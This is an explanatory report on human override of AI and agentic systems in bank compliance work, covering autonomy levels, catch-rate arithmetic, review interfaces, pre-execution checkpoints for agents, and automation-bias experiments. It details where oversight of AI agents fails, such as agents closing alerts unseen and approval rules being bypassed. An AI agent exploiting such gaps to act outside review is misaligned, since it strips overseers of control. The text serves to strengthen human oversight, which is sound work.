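# Human override in AI systems for compliance work: design, failure in organisations new to AI, and procurement

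## What is a human override in AI-assisted compliance work?

A human override happens when a person rejects, changes, stops or reverses something an AI system has recommended or done, and this affects the outcome. In compliance work, which keeps an organisation within the law, the staff who review what software flags usually have the power to override. They check payments for signs of money laundering (moving criminal money through ordinary transactions to hide where it came from). They also compare customers with sanctions lists, which name the people and companies a government forbids others to deal with, and look into suppliers. Organisations that hand part of this work to AI commonly keep a person in the process to catch the system's mistakes. Whether that person can catch them depends first of all on what they can change. Researchers have studied this mostly in medicine, courts, retail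 and public administration, rather than in compliance teams.

### One alert, from flag to report

Under the Bank Secrecy Act, the main American law against money laundering, a bank must send the government a suspicious activity report about any transaction of $5,000 or more where it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect laundering or another illegal purpose. The FFIEC, the council through which US banking regulators set common examination standards, divides this work into stages in its manual for bank examiners, *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*. A system or an employee flags unusual activity, staff investigate it, someone with authority decides whether to report it, and the bank files the report and keeps watching the account.

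In a hypothetical case, a self-employed house painter who normally receives modest payments from households is sent $62,000 by a company abroad. Monitoring software compares the payment with the customer's history and with similar customers' accounts, then raises an alert, which is a flag on a transaction, customer or document for a possible breach of a rule. An alert on its own is weak evidence. FFIEC lists inheritances, gifts and property sales among the legitimate events that can trigger one. A bank normally has 30 days to file a report, starting only once a review has found the activity suspicious.

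An analyst reviewing an anti-money-laundering alert usually has to gather the account history, the customer's file and whatever else seems relevant. With AI, much of that reading is done before the analyst opens the alert. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (Torres, Cheng and Hu, 2026) describes one design for this first sorting of alerts, which uses a large language model (an AI that reads and writes text) and was tested on synthetic data. The model receives the rule that triggered the alert, the surrounding transactions, the customer's profile, the bank's own policies and, where available, notes on earlier cases. It recommends dismissing, monitoring or escalating the alert, and provides a confidence score, a written reason, the evidence behind each main claim, and next steps such as searching further back in time or requesting a missing document.

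For the house painter, the AI might recommend, with high confidence, dismissing the alert because the customer sold a holiday flat and the sale contract on file matches the amount. The analyst is now the reviewer, the person who sees the AI's output and may override it. If the reviewer accepts the recommendation, the result is a closure, the decision that an alert needs no further action. If the reviewer instead finds that the buyer named in the contract is not the company that paid, they reject the recommendation and escalate the alert. An investigator then researches the payment and recommends for or against a report, and a final decision maker, a person or a committee, decides whether to file one.

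That rejection counts as an override even if the committee ends up reporting nothing, because acceptance would have ended the matter there. "Effect on the outcome" means an effect on the step that the AI's output would otherwise have settled.

### When an agent closes the alert itself

Some banks and vendors have moved beyond AI that only makes recommendations. *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 2026) defines agentic AI in its glossary as autonomous systems that carry out complex, multi-step work without continuous human intervention. Such an agent may be limited to research. FNBO, an Omaha bank, says that agents halve the time its staff need to research fraud, sanctions and money-laundering alerts (Crosman, 2026, *How FNBO uses agentic AI to investigate financial crime*).

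An agent may also settle the alert itself. According to RegTech Analyst's *SymphonyAI agents cut sanctions workload by 90%*, agents from the software vendor SymphonyAI dismissed false sanctions matches on their own in a trial. When they could not find enough evidence, they passed the alert to a person with a written justification. McKinsey's *How agentic AI can change the way banks fight financial crime* outlines the same arrangement on a larger scale, where people are needed only for exceptions, oversight and coaching, and one practitioner can typically supervise twenty or more agents. Both accounts come from the side of the market that sells these systems or advises on them.

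Under such a system, the agent would find a contract matching the amount of the house painter's payment and close the alert, and nobody would compare the names. A reviewer with full authority to override the agent would never get the chance to do so. Escalation by the agent does not fix this, because the agent escalates cases where its evidence looks thin, and here the evidence looked good. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, warns in its *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025) that even a system that registers high uncertainty may have no mechanism for handing the case to a person.

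The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance distinguishes four levels of autonomy, which differ in the room they leave for an override.

| Level | What happens to the house painter's alert | Room for an override |
|---|---|---|
| Human support | The AI recommends closure and the reviewer decides | The reviewer rejects the recommendation |
| Human-in-the-loop | The AI prepares the closure and waits for approval | The reviewer withholds approval |
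| Human-on-the-loop | The AI closes the alert and a person can intervene | Someone reopens the alert, if anyone notices it |
| Human-out-of-the-loop | The AI closes the alert | None |

People often use "human in the loop" loosely for any of the levels that involve a person. A buyer therefore learns little from a vendor's promise of a human in the loop unless the vendor also specifies what that person can do to a single alert, and when.

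### What an override is not

Human oversight is a broader term than human override. The European Union paper uses it for the active involvement of at least one person who monitors a system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene if necessary. An override is the intervention itself. If the AI is right all week, a reviewer can properly oversee it without overriding it once.

When an AI system requires approval before action, its output has no effect until a person consents. This gives the person an opportunity to override the AI, but an override happens only if they refuse or change something. If nobody ever does, reviewers may be rubber-stamping the output, which means approving it without real examination, but an AI that made no mistakes would leave the same record.

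Sampling means that people check a selection of outputs after those outputs have taken effect. It suits volumes too high for people to check every output. The European Union paper points out that harm may already have happened by the time of the check, and that errors outside the sample can go unnoticed. If a sampler finds a wrongly closed case, recording the error provides information about the system, but an override happens only if the sampler, or someone the sampler alerts, reopens the case.

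A stop control takes the whole system out of service. It is the right tool when a faulty update starts closing hundreds of alerts, because it prevents further closures, but it does not reopen the alerts already closed. Stopping a single action, such as cancelling an account freeze before it takes effect, is an override in the ordinary sense.

Reversing a completed action falls under the definition, but anyone who designs or buys a system should count it separately from an override made before the action. How much a reversal achieves depends on the action. Reopening yesterday's alert takes almost no effort, but recalling a payment that has left the bank may be impossible.

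An appeal is a request from the person affected, such as a customer who asks the bank to unblock an account. It leads to an override only if someone at the bank grants it. Appeals are an especially weak safeguard in anti-money-laundering work. A bank may not tell the people involved in a transaction that it has reported them, so they can hardly complain about the report. FFIEC notes that even the non-existence of a report must stay confidential. And when an alert is wrongly closed, no customer has a reason to complain.

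### Hard cases

Some arrangements look like overrides and fail the definition, or pass it only in part.

An analyst who can comment on the agent's closures but cannot change them does not have an override. The comment can lead to an override if another person must read it before the closure takes effect and has the authority to change the result. That person then makes the override, and the analyst supplies the reason for it.

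A compliance manager who can switch the tool off but cannot change an individual decision has only a stop control. If the tool wrongly closes one alert and correctly closes a thousand others, the manager must either accept the mistake or give up the tool, and in most offices will accept it. An organisation with only a stop control has no human override for individual alerts, where nearly all the mistakes occur.

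Suppose an AI system freezes an account on Monday, a rent payment bounces on Tuesday, and a reviewer lifts the freeze on Thursday. The override takes effect from Thursday but does not undo the bounced payment. The case is therefore a reversal with partial effect, and a bank measuring whether its reviewers correct errors in time should not count it as a full success.

Staff may also have a written right to override that they can't use in practice. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories, each with a different level of support. Advisers had formal authority to change the category, but some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes because they feared scrutiny from above, according to the European Union paper. Advisers had no override in the sense used here if their manager prohibited changes, but if the manager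 only discouraged them, advisers could still override the algorithm and risked their manager's disapproval by doing so.

### Missed cases and needless escalations

A missed case is an alert that a reviewer or an agent closed and should have escalated. The suspicious money moves on and nobody tells the authorities. The opposite error, a needless escalation, sends harmless activity to investigators, which takes up their time and may lead to a government report about someone who did nothing wrong. Needless escalations also contribute to missed cases. Torres and colleagues describe monitoring rules that generate large numbers of alerts, few of which lead to a report, while risky patterns wait in the same queue. A reviewer who escalates everything to be safe lengthens the next queue in the same way.

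Rejecting an AI's output is an override whether or not the person is right. Rejecting a correct output is a false override, which can lead to a needless escalation if the AI recommended closing the case, or a missed case if it recommended escalation.

A needless escalation tends to come to light because someone reviews the case again. For example, an investigator who reviews the house painter's payment may learn within days that the buyer paid through a company he owns. A closed alert normally gets no second review, and US rules do little to ensure one. Banks do not have to confirm the underlying crime, because investigating it is law enforcement's job. FFIEC calls the decision to file a report "an inherently subjective judgment", so two careful people may reach different decisions on the same file. FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that receives the reports, stated jointly with the banking regulators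 in *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025) that a bank has no duty to document a decision not to file. If a bank chooses to document one, a short statement is usually enough. The examiners' manual still contains older advice to record the specific reason, under a notice that refers readers to the newer answers.

Neither agency says so, but it is hard to avoid concluding that a bank seldom learns whether it was right to close an alert. Sometimes it gets new information from outside. For instance, a grand jury subpoena about a customer should prompt the bank to review the account, which may expose an old mistake. Most closures are never checked this way, so a bank's archive of closed alerts records what reviewers decided, which may not have been correct. The same caution applies to the SymphonyAI trial, which measured, among other things, agreement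 between agents and human investigators, because agreement can be very high even when both miss the same cases.

### Habits of reviewers and of organisations

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite contrary evidence, or without looking for any. For example, a reviewer reads in the machine's output that the contract matches the amount and does not open the contract to check. The European Union paper argues that when a person accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the decision is in effect automated, even though a human gave the final approval.

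Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice even when it is better than one's own judgment. A reviewer who remembers one embarrassing recommendation from last month may keep escalating cases for weeks that the system rightly recommended closing, and each of those escalations is a false override.

How an organisation handles change management can strengthen or weaken both habits. Change management is the planned handling of new roles, training, incentives and procedures when an organisation adopts a new way of working. If a bank introduces an AI but still rates analysts by the number of alerts they clear per hour, it hasn't changed the incentives, and a reviewer who stops to read the contract gets a lower rating.

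These problems weigh most on early-stage adopters, which are organisations in their first months or first two years of using AI for a given task, without settled roles, training or baseline data. Finance still has many of them. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance sorts AI adoption into four stages (Exploring, Piloting, Scaling and Transforming), and early-stage adopters mostly belong to the first two. The term applies to tasks as well as firms. A bank that has used machine learning for card fraud for ten years can still be an early-stage adopter of AI for reviewing sanctions alerts, with no record of how often its analysts erred before the AI was introduced and therefore no baseline for judging their decisions now.

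## What makes an override effective, and how is it built into a system?

A reviewer with the power to reject an AI's output may still correct very few of its mistakes. In the house painter's case, the analyst may never open the contract, or may notice the mismatched names late on a Friday and approve the closure anyway. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) that a person must meet four conditions to oversee an AI system effectively, and that meeting all four is enough: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. They take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk.

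### The four conditions

Causal power is the ability to change the system or its effects. How much a person needs depends on the setting. Someone working beside a factory robot may need a stop button, while someone checking an AI that assesses university applications may only need to be able to disregard its recommendation. Sterz and colleagues do not count "pseudo-options" as causal power, such as a broken stop button or actions that the workplace ignores by default.

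Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation to decide well. The person needs to understand, though not perfectly, what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions exist and what each would lead to. To judge the house painter's alert, the analyst has to see who bought the flat and who sent the money, and know why it matters if the two differ.

Self-control means the person can choose any of the available courses of action and carry it through. Lack of sleep can destroy it, and so can the job itself. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone who monitors a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job in which so little happens that a normal person's mind wanders.

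A person has fitting intentions if they want to reduce the risk and give other people's interests due weight. A reviewer who only wants to go home may meet the other three conditions and still let mistakes through. Frequent overrides can also come from bad intentions. For example, a racist overseeing university admissions could overrule the system whenever it ranked applicants of colour highly. Sterz and colleagues count this as ineffective oversight.

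On their account, causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make a person morally responsible for the outcome. They warn against treating this as a legal test, but a bank that blames an analyst for a missed case should still be able to show that the analyst had the means to know better and to act. In *Don't blame me* (2026), a study of people overseeing a drone, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to the drone's crash than those who had one.

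The four conditions come from conceptual argument. Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and leave open how much of it a given job requires. Only observation can show whether reviewers in a real office meet the conditions.

### Who oversees what

Banks spread oversight over many people. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) provides a way to map it by separating the task layer from the oversight layer. The task layer contains the job, the AI that does or assists it, the people who use the AI, and the rules and deadlines they work under. The oversight layer contains the people, tools and procedures that monitor the task layer and intervene when something goes wrong. The layers describe roles, so one person can work in both. For example, an analyst works in the task layer when using the AI's summary to understand an alert, and in the oversight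 layer when rejecting the AI's recommendation.

Gaube and colleagues also divide oversight by what it acts on. Real-time oversight corrects single outputs before they cause harm. Systemic oversight looks at patterns over days or weeks and changes the system, the task or the staffing. Compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual duties, for instance when a compliance officer orders the retraining of a model. Despite the name "compliance oversight", an analyst in a compliance department who reviews alerts is mostly doing real-time oversight.

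Human overrides of individual alerts are a form of real-time oversight, but they work badly without systemic oversight. Suppose analysts correct the same mistake about property sales forty times a month. If nobody who can change the system hears about it, the mistake will keep recurring, and analysts will sometimes miss it.

Gaube and colleagues also distinguish three demands that an organisation can place on its overseers, in rising order of difficulty:

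- Handover requires a person to take over when the AI fails or reaches the limit of its competence.
- Error detection requires a person to notice that an output is wrong and decide whether to override it.
- Synergy requires a person to correct the wrong outputs and leave the right ones alone, up to the point where person and AI together do better than either would alone.

When an agent passes a sanctions match to a person because it lacks evidence, only a competent handover is needed. The house painter's alert requires error detection, since the AI gives no sign that something is wrong. Synergy is harder still to achieve because false overrides count against it. Many vendors who say their agents "escalate exceptions" are promising handover, which a buyer can easily mistake for error detection.

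The framework grew out of a 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science meetings. Gaube and colleagues turned it into a template and tried it on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, filling in the template showed that two designated overseers might each leave a problem to the other. The trials indicate that the template helps people find gaps in a plan. They did not measure whether it reduces harm, and none concerned compliance work.

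### The catch rate as a chain

Neither group puts numbers on its conditions, but a simple calculation can do so. An AI's error gets corrected only if four things happen in order. The case has to reach a reviewer, the reviewer has to detect the error, act on it, and do so in time for the act to take effect. Each step has a probability that is conditional on the steps before it:

- r is the probability that a wrong output reaches a reviewer.
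- d is the probability that a reviewer who receives it detects the error.
- a is the probability that a reviewer who has detected the error acts on it.
- e is the probability that the act takes effect in time.

The catch rate, the share of the AI's wrong outputs that reviewers correct in time, is then

catch rate = r × d × a × e

The following figures are illustrative and don't come from any bank. An AI recommends closing 10,000 alerts, and 200 of these recommendations are wrong. Reviewers check all 10,000. They detect three quarters of the errors (150) and correct four fifths of those (120), always in time, which leaves 80 missed cases. The table compares this with two weaker arrangements.

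| Arrangement | r | d | a | e | Caught | Not caught in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers see every closure | 1 | 0.75 | 0.8 | 1 | 120 | 80 |
| Reviewers see a random 20% | 0.2 | 0.75 | 0.8 | 1 | 24 | 176 |
| Reviewers see every closure, but half the overrides come too late | 1 | 0.75 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 60 | 140 |

Of the 80 missed cases in the first row, reviewers failed to notice 50 and noticed the other 30 but let them pass. Better evidence on the screen might reduce the 50, but it would not affect the 30, which are more likely due to workload, incentives or fear of the boss.

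Any weak step also limits how many errors the whole process can catch. If reviewers see only a random 20% sample, they would catch about 40 of the 200 errors even if they never made a mistake. More training can't raise that limit, so the bank would need to change the sampling instead.

With a smaller sample, reviewers have more time for each case and may well detect more of the errors they see. But in this example, full review would catch as few errors as the sample only if its detection rate fell from 0.75 to 0.15. The better argument for sampling is that full review requires five times as much reading.

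A bank can also do better than a random sample if it knows where the errors are. The probability that a wrong output is reviewed, r, equals the share of all outputs reviewed only when the selection is random. If the 20% the bank chose included 60% of the errors, reviewers would catch 72. If the bank chose the alerts that looked riskiest, but the errors were mostly in alerts that looked safe, reviewers might catch fewer than 24.

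The formula leaves out the 9,800 correct recommendations. If reviewers wrongly rejected 5% of them, they would create 490 needless escalations while catching 120 errors, so a bank can't tell from the catch rate alone whether its overrides do more good than harm.

The four conditions correspond only roughly to the links in the chain. Causal power mainly affects r and e, and epistemic access mainly affects d. Self-control matters for both noticing and acting, and fitting intentions matter most for a. Some problems weaken several links at once. Sterz and colleagues point out that a person with only seconds to respond may neither understand the warning nor manage to press the button.

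### Getting the case and the evidence to the reviewer

When people can't review every alert, the system needs a way to choose which ones they see. Sterz and colleagues describe a statistical method called conformal prediction, in which the AI gives a set of possible answers instead of one. The method guarantees that the set contains the right answer with at least a chosen probability, say 95%. If the set contains only "dismiss", the system closes the alert on its own. If it contains both "dismiss" and "escalate", a person chooses between them. Research has found that on some tasks people decide more accurately when their choice is limited to such a set. The set can still omit the right answer, though. If it contains only "dismiss" for an alert that should be escalated, the system closes the alert without human review.

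Once a case arrives, the reviewer needs to see the evidence beside the recommendation. In the alert-sorting system of Torres and colleagues, the language model receives a limited set of documents, each with its own identifier, and must cite at least one in every paragraph of its reasoning. It lists supporting evidence separately from evidence that contradicts the recommendation or is missing. A program checks that each cited item exists and that key amounts and dates match, and returns faulty drafts to the model with a description of the specific error. The system then changes or removes a fact given as a basis for the recommendation, to test whether the recommendation and the reasoning change as they should.

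Torres and colleagues tested the design mainly on a public set of 20,000 synthetic alerts, generated from a statistical model of confidential data from the bank Spar Nord. Without retrieved documents, only 62% of the language model's citations pointed to items that existed, and the cited evidence supported 54% of its sentences. In the full system, these figures rose to 98% and 88%. The system did less well on the test for decorative citations, in which Torres and colleagues removed a key piece of evidence. The model adjusted properly in 76% of cases, so in about a quarter of them the stated reason may not have driven the recommendation.

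The full system also recognised only 75% of the alerts that deserved escalation, and 53% of its escalations were correct. A bank using it would depend on reviewers to catch the quarter it missed, each of which would reach them with a well-referenced recommendation to dismiss or monitor. No analysts took part in the test, so it is unclear whether good citations help reviewers find such errors or make them more comfortable accepting the recommendation. The house painter's contract would pass a citation check, because the document exists and contains the right amount.

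Torres and colleagues propose saving computing costs by running the full process only on alerts that score as high-risk or ambiguous. This deserves caution because wrongly closed alerts are likely to include many that scored low, and reviewers would have the least evidence on those.

A designer can also show the AI's uncertainty. A confidence score may help a reviewer decide which alerts need more time, but Sterz and colleagues report inconsistent benefits. Scores also do little to expose high-confidence mistakes. Reviewers who start with the lowest-confidence alerts will reach those mistakes, such as the one about the house painter, last.

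The order in which a system presents information may matter as much as the content. A judge who sees a high risk score for a defendant tends to notice the facts that fit it, and the same could happen to an analyst who reads "dismiss" before anything else. Sterz and colleagues mention that the system can make people think about the case for a while before they make a final decision, or withhold its output until they have formed their own view. Forced thinking seems to counter the effect in part, although people like such systems less. It also takes up some of the time the AI was supposed to save, so a bank might reserve it for the types of alert where a missed case would be worst. Experiments could measure how often people detect wrong outputs, with and without such help.

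### Making rejection as easy as acceptance

Some reviewers who notice an error will accept the recommendation anyway if accepting takes one click and rejecting takes a form, a drop-down menu and a conversation with a supervisor. The obvious design is to put "accept" and "reject" side by side and require the same number of steps for each. The argument for this design rests on common sense about effort, and one study of oversight interfaces complicates it.

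*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes four workshops, each with two two-hour sessions, involving twelve people with grading experience in computer science or psychology. Participants first had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 exam answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. They then discussed the experience and designed a better interface on paper. Most had begun by regrading every answer themselves, which they later judged inefficient and frustrating. Participants wanted to understand their role and the AI, contribute something meaningful, and have contact with colleagues and the AI.

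Two of the four groups left out an accept-or-reject choice for each answer and provided only a button to finish the whole task. They felt that deciding on every item pulled them back into grading. One group also separated finding errors from fixing them.

The serious drawback of this solution for compliance work is that, without a decision on each alert, everything the reviewer doesn't touch counts as accepted. That may be tolerable for exam grades, which students can see and challenge, but nobody challenges a wrongly closed alert. The workshops show that a button on every item can encourage people to redo the AI's work, and a bank should expect the same if it gives analysts a long queue and an unclear task. The study didn't test the paper designs or measure how many grading errors people found, so it can't show which layout helps people catch more. A sensible compromise would be to require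 an explicit choice on every alert that needs approval, and to drop per-item buttons only where reviewers examine samples or patterns.

A timer can also make acceptance the default, since some approval systems let an action go ahead if nobody objects within a set period. If an analyst has 300 closures waiting and the timer runs out on 180, the analyst has not meaningfully reviewed those 180, even if the system records them as "reviewed". When the timer expires, the system should leave the case open or pass it to someone else.

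An organisation that wants to learn from overrides needs to know why they happened. According to Sterz and colleagues, having to justify a decision may make people more attentive. They also suggest, without having tested it, that people who must file a report after every override may hold back when they lack a good explanation. An analyst may have a justified suspicion long before they can write it up. Short reason codes reduce the effort. The analyst picks "names do not match" or "document missing" from a list and can add a sentence. Asking for a code on acceptances as well would remove the difference in effort between accepting and overriding, though people may then click the first code on the list. In American banks, closing a case already takes less paperwork than reporting it, since a bank need not document a decision not to report.

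Some reviewers will notice that something is wrong but be unable to fix it. They need a third option, escalation to someone with more knowledge or authority. Gaube and colleagues include this in their framework as a flag that real-time overseers send to those who can change the system. Their hiring example suggests that the flag should go to a named person, since two people who share a duty may each assume the other has dealt with it.

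### Making the override count

An override that comes too late does little good, and in the illustrative example lateness alone halved the catch rate. The most direct protection is to hold the action until a person approves it. IMDA, Singapore's telecommunications and media authority, recommends human approval at significant checkpoints in an agent's work, such as high-stakes or irreversible actions. It also recommends regular audits to check that human oversight still works. Its guidance doesn't include figures on how many errors such holds prevent. Holds also have a drawback, because most of the payments they delay will be legitimate.

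The override then has to reach every system that acted on the original output. When an analyst reopens the house painter's alert, the closure may already have lowered the customer's risk score or released another payment. If the override changes only the case file, those effects remain. Some AI systems, such as the one by Torres and colleagues, also consult earlier cases. If a bank corrected a closure in one database but not in the archive that the model searches, the model could use the wrong decision as a precedent for the next alert. A buyer can test this by overriding a few cases in a demonstration and then looking for the old result in every connected system.

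Finally, the system should keep a log of what the reviewer saw. Many logs record the recommendation, the decision and the time. To understand a missed case, a bank also needs to know which documents were on the screen, which ones the reviewer opened, what confidence score appeared and which version of the AI produced it. Otherwise it can't tell a reviewer who overlooked the buyer's name from one who had no way to see it. A log doesn't catch errors by itself. Analysts who believe management uses it to time their clicks may also start opening documents just so the log shows they did.

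### Keeping reviewers engaged

A well-built control does little if the people using it stop caring. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) reports a longer study of this problem by the research group behind the grading workshops. Eight university tutors oversaw an AI learning assistant used by 159 statistics students. Each week the tutors read anonymised conversations and gave feedback on at least five of them. Over three months, the researchers attended twelve weekly meetings, held two workshops and collected four rounds of questionnaires.

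By the first workshop, after six weeks, the tutors described the work as boring, tedious and tiring. They had enough freedom in how they did it and could manage the amount, but didn't know whether their feedback changed anything. One of them objected that the task was time-consuming "for the wrong reasons". In week nine the researchers introduced six changes:

- a filter for choosing which conversations to review
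- a way to save conversations for later
- comments on the tutors' own feedback
- a page for sharing cases with other tutors
- messages to students
- one update of the assistant's instructions, based on the tutors' feedback so far

The tutors valued the filter and the sharing page most. After about three weeks with the new interface, all but one reported a greater sense of mastery in their questionnaires. They still doubted whether their feedback mattered, which is understandable, as the assistant had changed only once in response to it. The researchers conclude that a better interface can't make up for a missing connection between overseers' actions and the system's later behaviour.

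The second limit they found was that the tutors disagreed with each other, and sometimes with themselves, about what a good answer from the assistant looked like. An interface can make such disagreements visible, but someone in charge has to decide on the standard. The same would apply to a bank that asked analysts to correct an AI's closures before agreeing on what makes a payment suspicious enough to escalate.

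The study provides little evidence about catch rates because it had only eight tutors and did not count the errors they found. Reading student chats is also very different from reviewing alerts. Analysts would probably get bored too, since alert review is also repetitive and its results are even harder to see. Copying the popular filter would be riskier, because analysts who could choose their own alerts might enjoy the work more but leave the dull ones unread, including some wrong closures. In the earlier workshops, some participants had considered checking whichever answers were easiest or most fun. A bank could let analysts choose the order of their work but still require them to finish the queue. It could also regularly tell them what happened to the alerts they escalated, as far as confidentiality allows.

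### Which actions should an agent have to clear first?

Agents make the first and last links of the chain harder to secure because they can act before anyone looks. A designer therefore has to decide which actions need prior approval. IMDA's advice to hold high-stakes or irreversible actions for approval is a good start, but it doesn't quite fit compliance work. Closing an alert is easy to reverse and usually looks minor, so an agent might be allowed to do it without approval, even though a wrong closure usually stays hidden. A bank should also consider whether a mistake would come to light on its own. One reasonable division follows.

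| Agent's action | Can the bank undo it? | Would a mistake come to light? | Approval in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search the account history | Nothing to undo | Often, when someone reads the file | No |
| Close an alert | Easily | Seldom | For riskier types, plus a random share of the rest |
| Freeze an account | Only from then on | Soon, because the customer complains | Yes, unless the delay would defeat the purpose |
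| Release a held payment | Often not | Seldom | Yes |
| File a report with the authorities | Only by a later correction | Seldom | Yes |

OCBC Bank in Singapore keeps people in a comparable position when it uses a tool to examine where customers' wealth comes from. Blockport's *Singapore tightens agentic AI guidance for physical systems* describes an IMDA case study of the tool, which reads documents and drafts memos. People review its work at critical points, and designated reviewers give the final approval.

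An approval rule is only useful if the agent can't bypass it. In July 2026 the Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's financial regulator, published a framework with banks and technology firms to prevent such bypasses, called Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR). It places a checkpoint between an agent's decision and its execution. According to Fintech News Singapore, SAFR is meant for agents that can act on their own, for example by initiating payments, approving credit or filing regulatory reports, and not for AI that only makes recommendations.

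Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* (2026) describes how the checkpoint works. The agent submits a structured record of what it intends to do, why, and on what evidence. The system first checks the agent's identity against a register. It then retrieves the relevant rules from a repository, which can include laws, the institution's own policies and the customer's instructions. A component called the disposition engine compares the proposed action with these rules and chooses one of four outcomes: deny, escalate, auto-execute or observe. "Escalate" sends the action to a person, and "observe" lets it go ahead but marks it for monitoring. The system records the decision in an audit log that nobody can alter without leaving a trace.

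An institution can build this record into the agent or install a gateway that intercepts the agent's requests to other systems. The gateway is attractive to buyers because it works with agents they already have.

In the house painter's case, the agent would submit its intention to close the alert, with the contract as evidence. If the bank's rules required a person to approve closures involving foreign payments above $50,000, the engine would escalate the case, and an analyst would see it before the closure took effect. Without such a rule, the engine might execute the closure automatically, since the agent is registered and has stayed within its authority. The engine would compare the buyer with the payer only if the rules included that check. SAFR can raise r for the kinds of error a bank anticipates and secure e by holding the action, but it has much less influence on whether the analyst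 detects the error and acts on it.

According to Xinhua's *Singapore unveils safeguards framework for AI agents in finance* (2026), firms have tested SAFR in several areas, including compliance reviews. Xinhua and Baker McKenzie (2026) list uses but give no error rates, so the case for SAFR still rests on its design. Baker McKenzie also notes that the framework is neither regulatory guidance nor a statement of what supervisors expect. A bank that adopts it still has to write the rules and decide how many escalated cases its analysts can read properly in a day. If the rules send them 2,000 cases a day and they have time for 200, the hold will prevent early execution, but the analysts will be under pressure to clear the cases as quickly as possible.

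## Do reviewers notice when the AI is wrong?

Reviewers catch some of an AI's mistakes and miss many others, even when they have the evidence and full authority to reject the output. Researchers have tested this mostly on doctors, by deliberately giving them wrong outputs and counting how many they correct. In the chain r × d × a × e, these experiments fix r and e at 1, because every wrong output reaches a reviewer and every correction comes in time. They measure d and a together, because a doctor who leaves a wrong answer standing may have missed the mistake, or may have suspected it and deferred to the AI.

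### An AI that gets steadily worse

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 doctors and final-year medical students to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI. They told participants that the AI had reached 96% accuracy in testing, but they had edited its recommendations to make them less and less reliable. The recommendations were right for 90% of the first ten recordings, then 60%, then 50%, and for none of the last ten. In the last ten, the graph on the screen also came from a different recording than the sound, as an extra sign of a malfunction.

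Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first ten recordings to 58% in the last ten. Every AI recommendation in the last ten was wrong, so participants correctly overrode 58% of those recommendations. Random guessing would have corrected about half.

Half of the participants had to classify each sound before they saw the AI's answer. These unaided answers were about as accurate at the end as at the start, so the recordings had not become harder. From the second set of ten onwards, people using the AI were more accurate than the AI but less accurate than people judging alone.

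Participants were also less accurate than the AI while it still worked well. In the first ten recordings, the AI was right 90% of the time and participants were right 81% of the time. Only one of those ten recommendations was wrong, so participants must have falsely overridden at least 9% of the correct ones.

Few participants noticed that the AI had become less reliable. After the experiment, six of the 48 mentioned it without prompting, and 18 said so when the researchers asked directly about changes. Average trust in the system fell only from 3.4 to 3.0 on a five-point scale. Among those who judged first, confidence in their own answers dropped sooner than trust in the AI, although those answers were no worse than before. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led people to doubt themselves instead of the AI.

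The experiment has limits. Only 11 participants were experienced doctors, although experience made no difference to the results. Few real systems fall from 90% to zero within 40 cases, and a slower or patchier decline might be harder to notice. The mismatched graphs also make it impossible to tell how much of the result in the last ten recordings came from the wrong recommendations alone.

### What earlier experiments had shown

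In the best-known earlier study, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists rate mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion with suggestions from an AI. Twelve of the 40 suggestions were deliberately wrong. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) reports the results by the radiologists' level of experience.

| Radiologists | Accuracy when the suggestion was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
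|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Sánchez treats such simulated experiments as signals that need following up, because they can't show how large or lasting the harm is in practice.

In the same year, Jabbour and colleagues reported a trial in which 457 clinicians had to recognise three conditions. Their accuracy without AI was 73.0%, according to McKnight's Senior Living. A sound AI model raised it by 2.9 percentage points, while a systematically biased one lowered it by 11.3.

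A trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 tested whether doctors cope better with AI errors when they know how AI fails and can choose whether to consult it. According to *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, all 44 participants had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the participants, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations.

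Doctors with error-free advice scored 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, and those with flawed advice scored 73.3%, a gap of 14 points after statistical adjustment. The scores cover all six cases, but the flawed advice contained errors in only three. If those errors didn't affect the other three cases, the gap in the cases with errors was about 28 points. About 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's summary of the trial, so the option to ignore the advice didn't protect them. Flawed advice still did substantial damage after the training, but the trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the training reduced that damage.

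### Does experience protect a reviewer?

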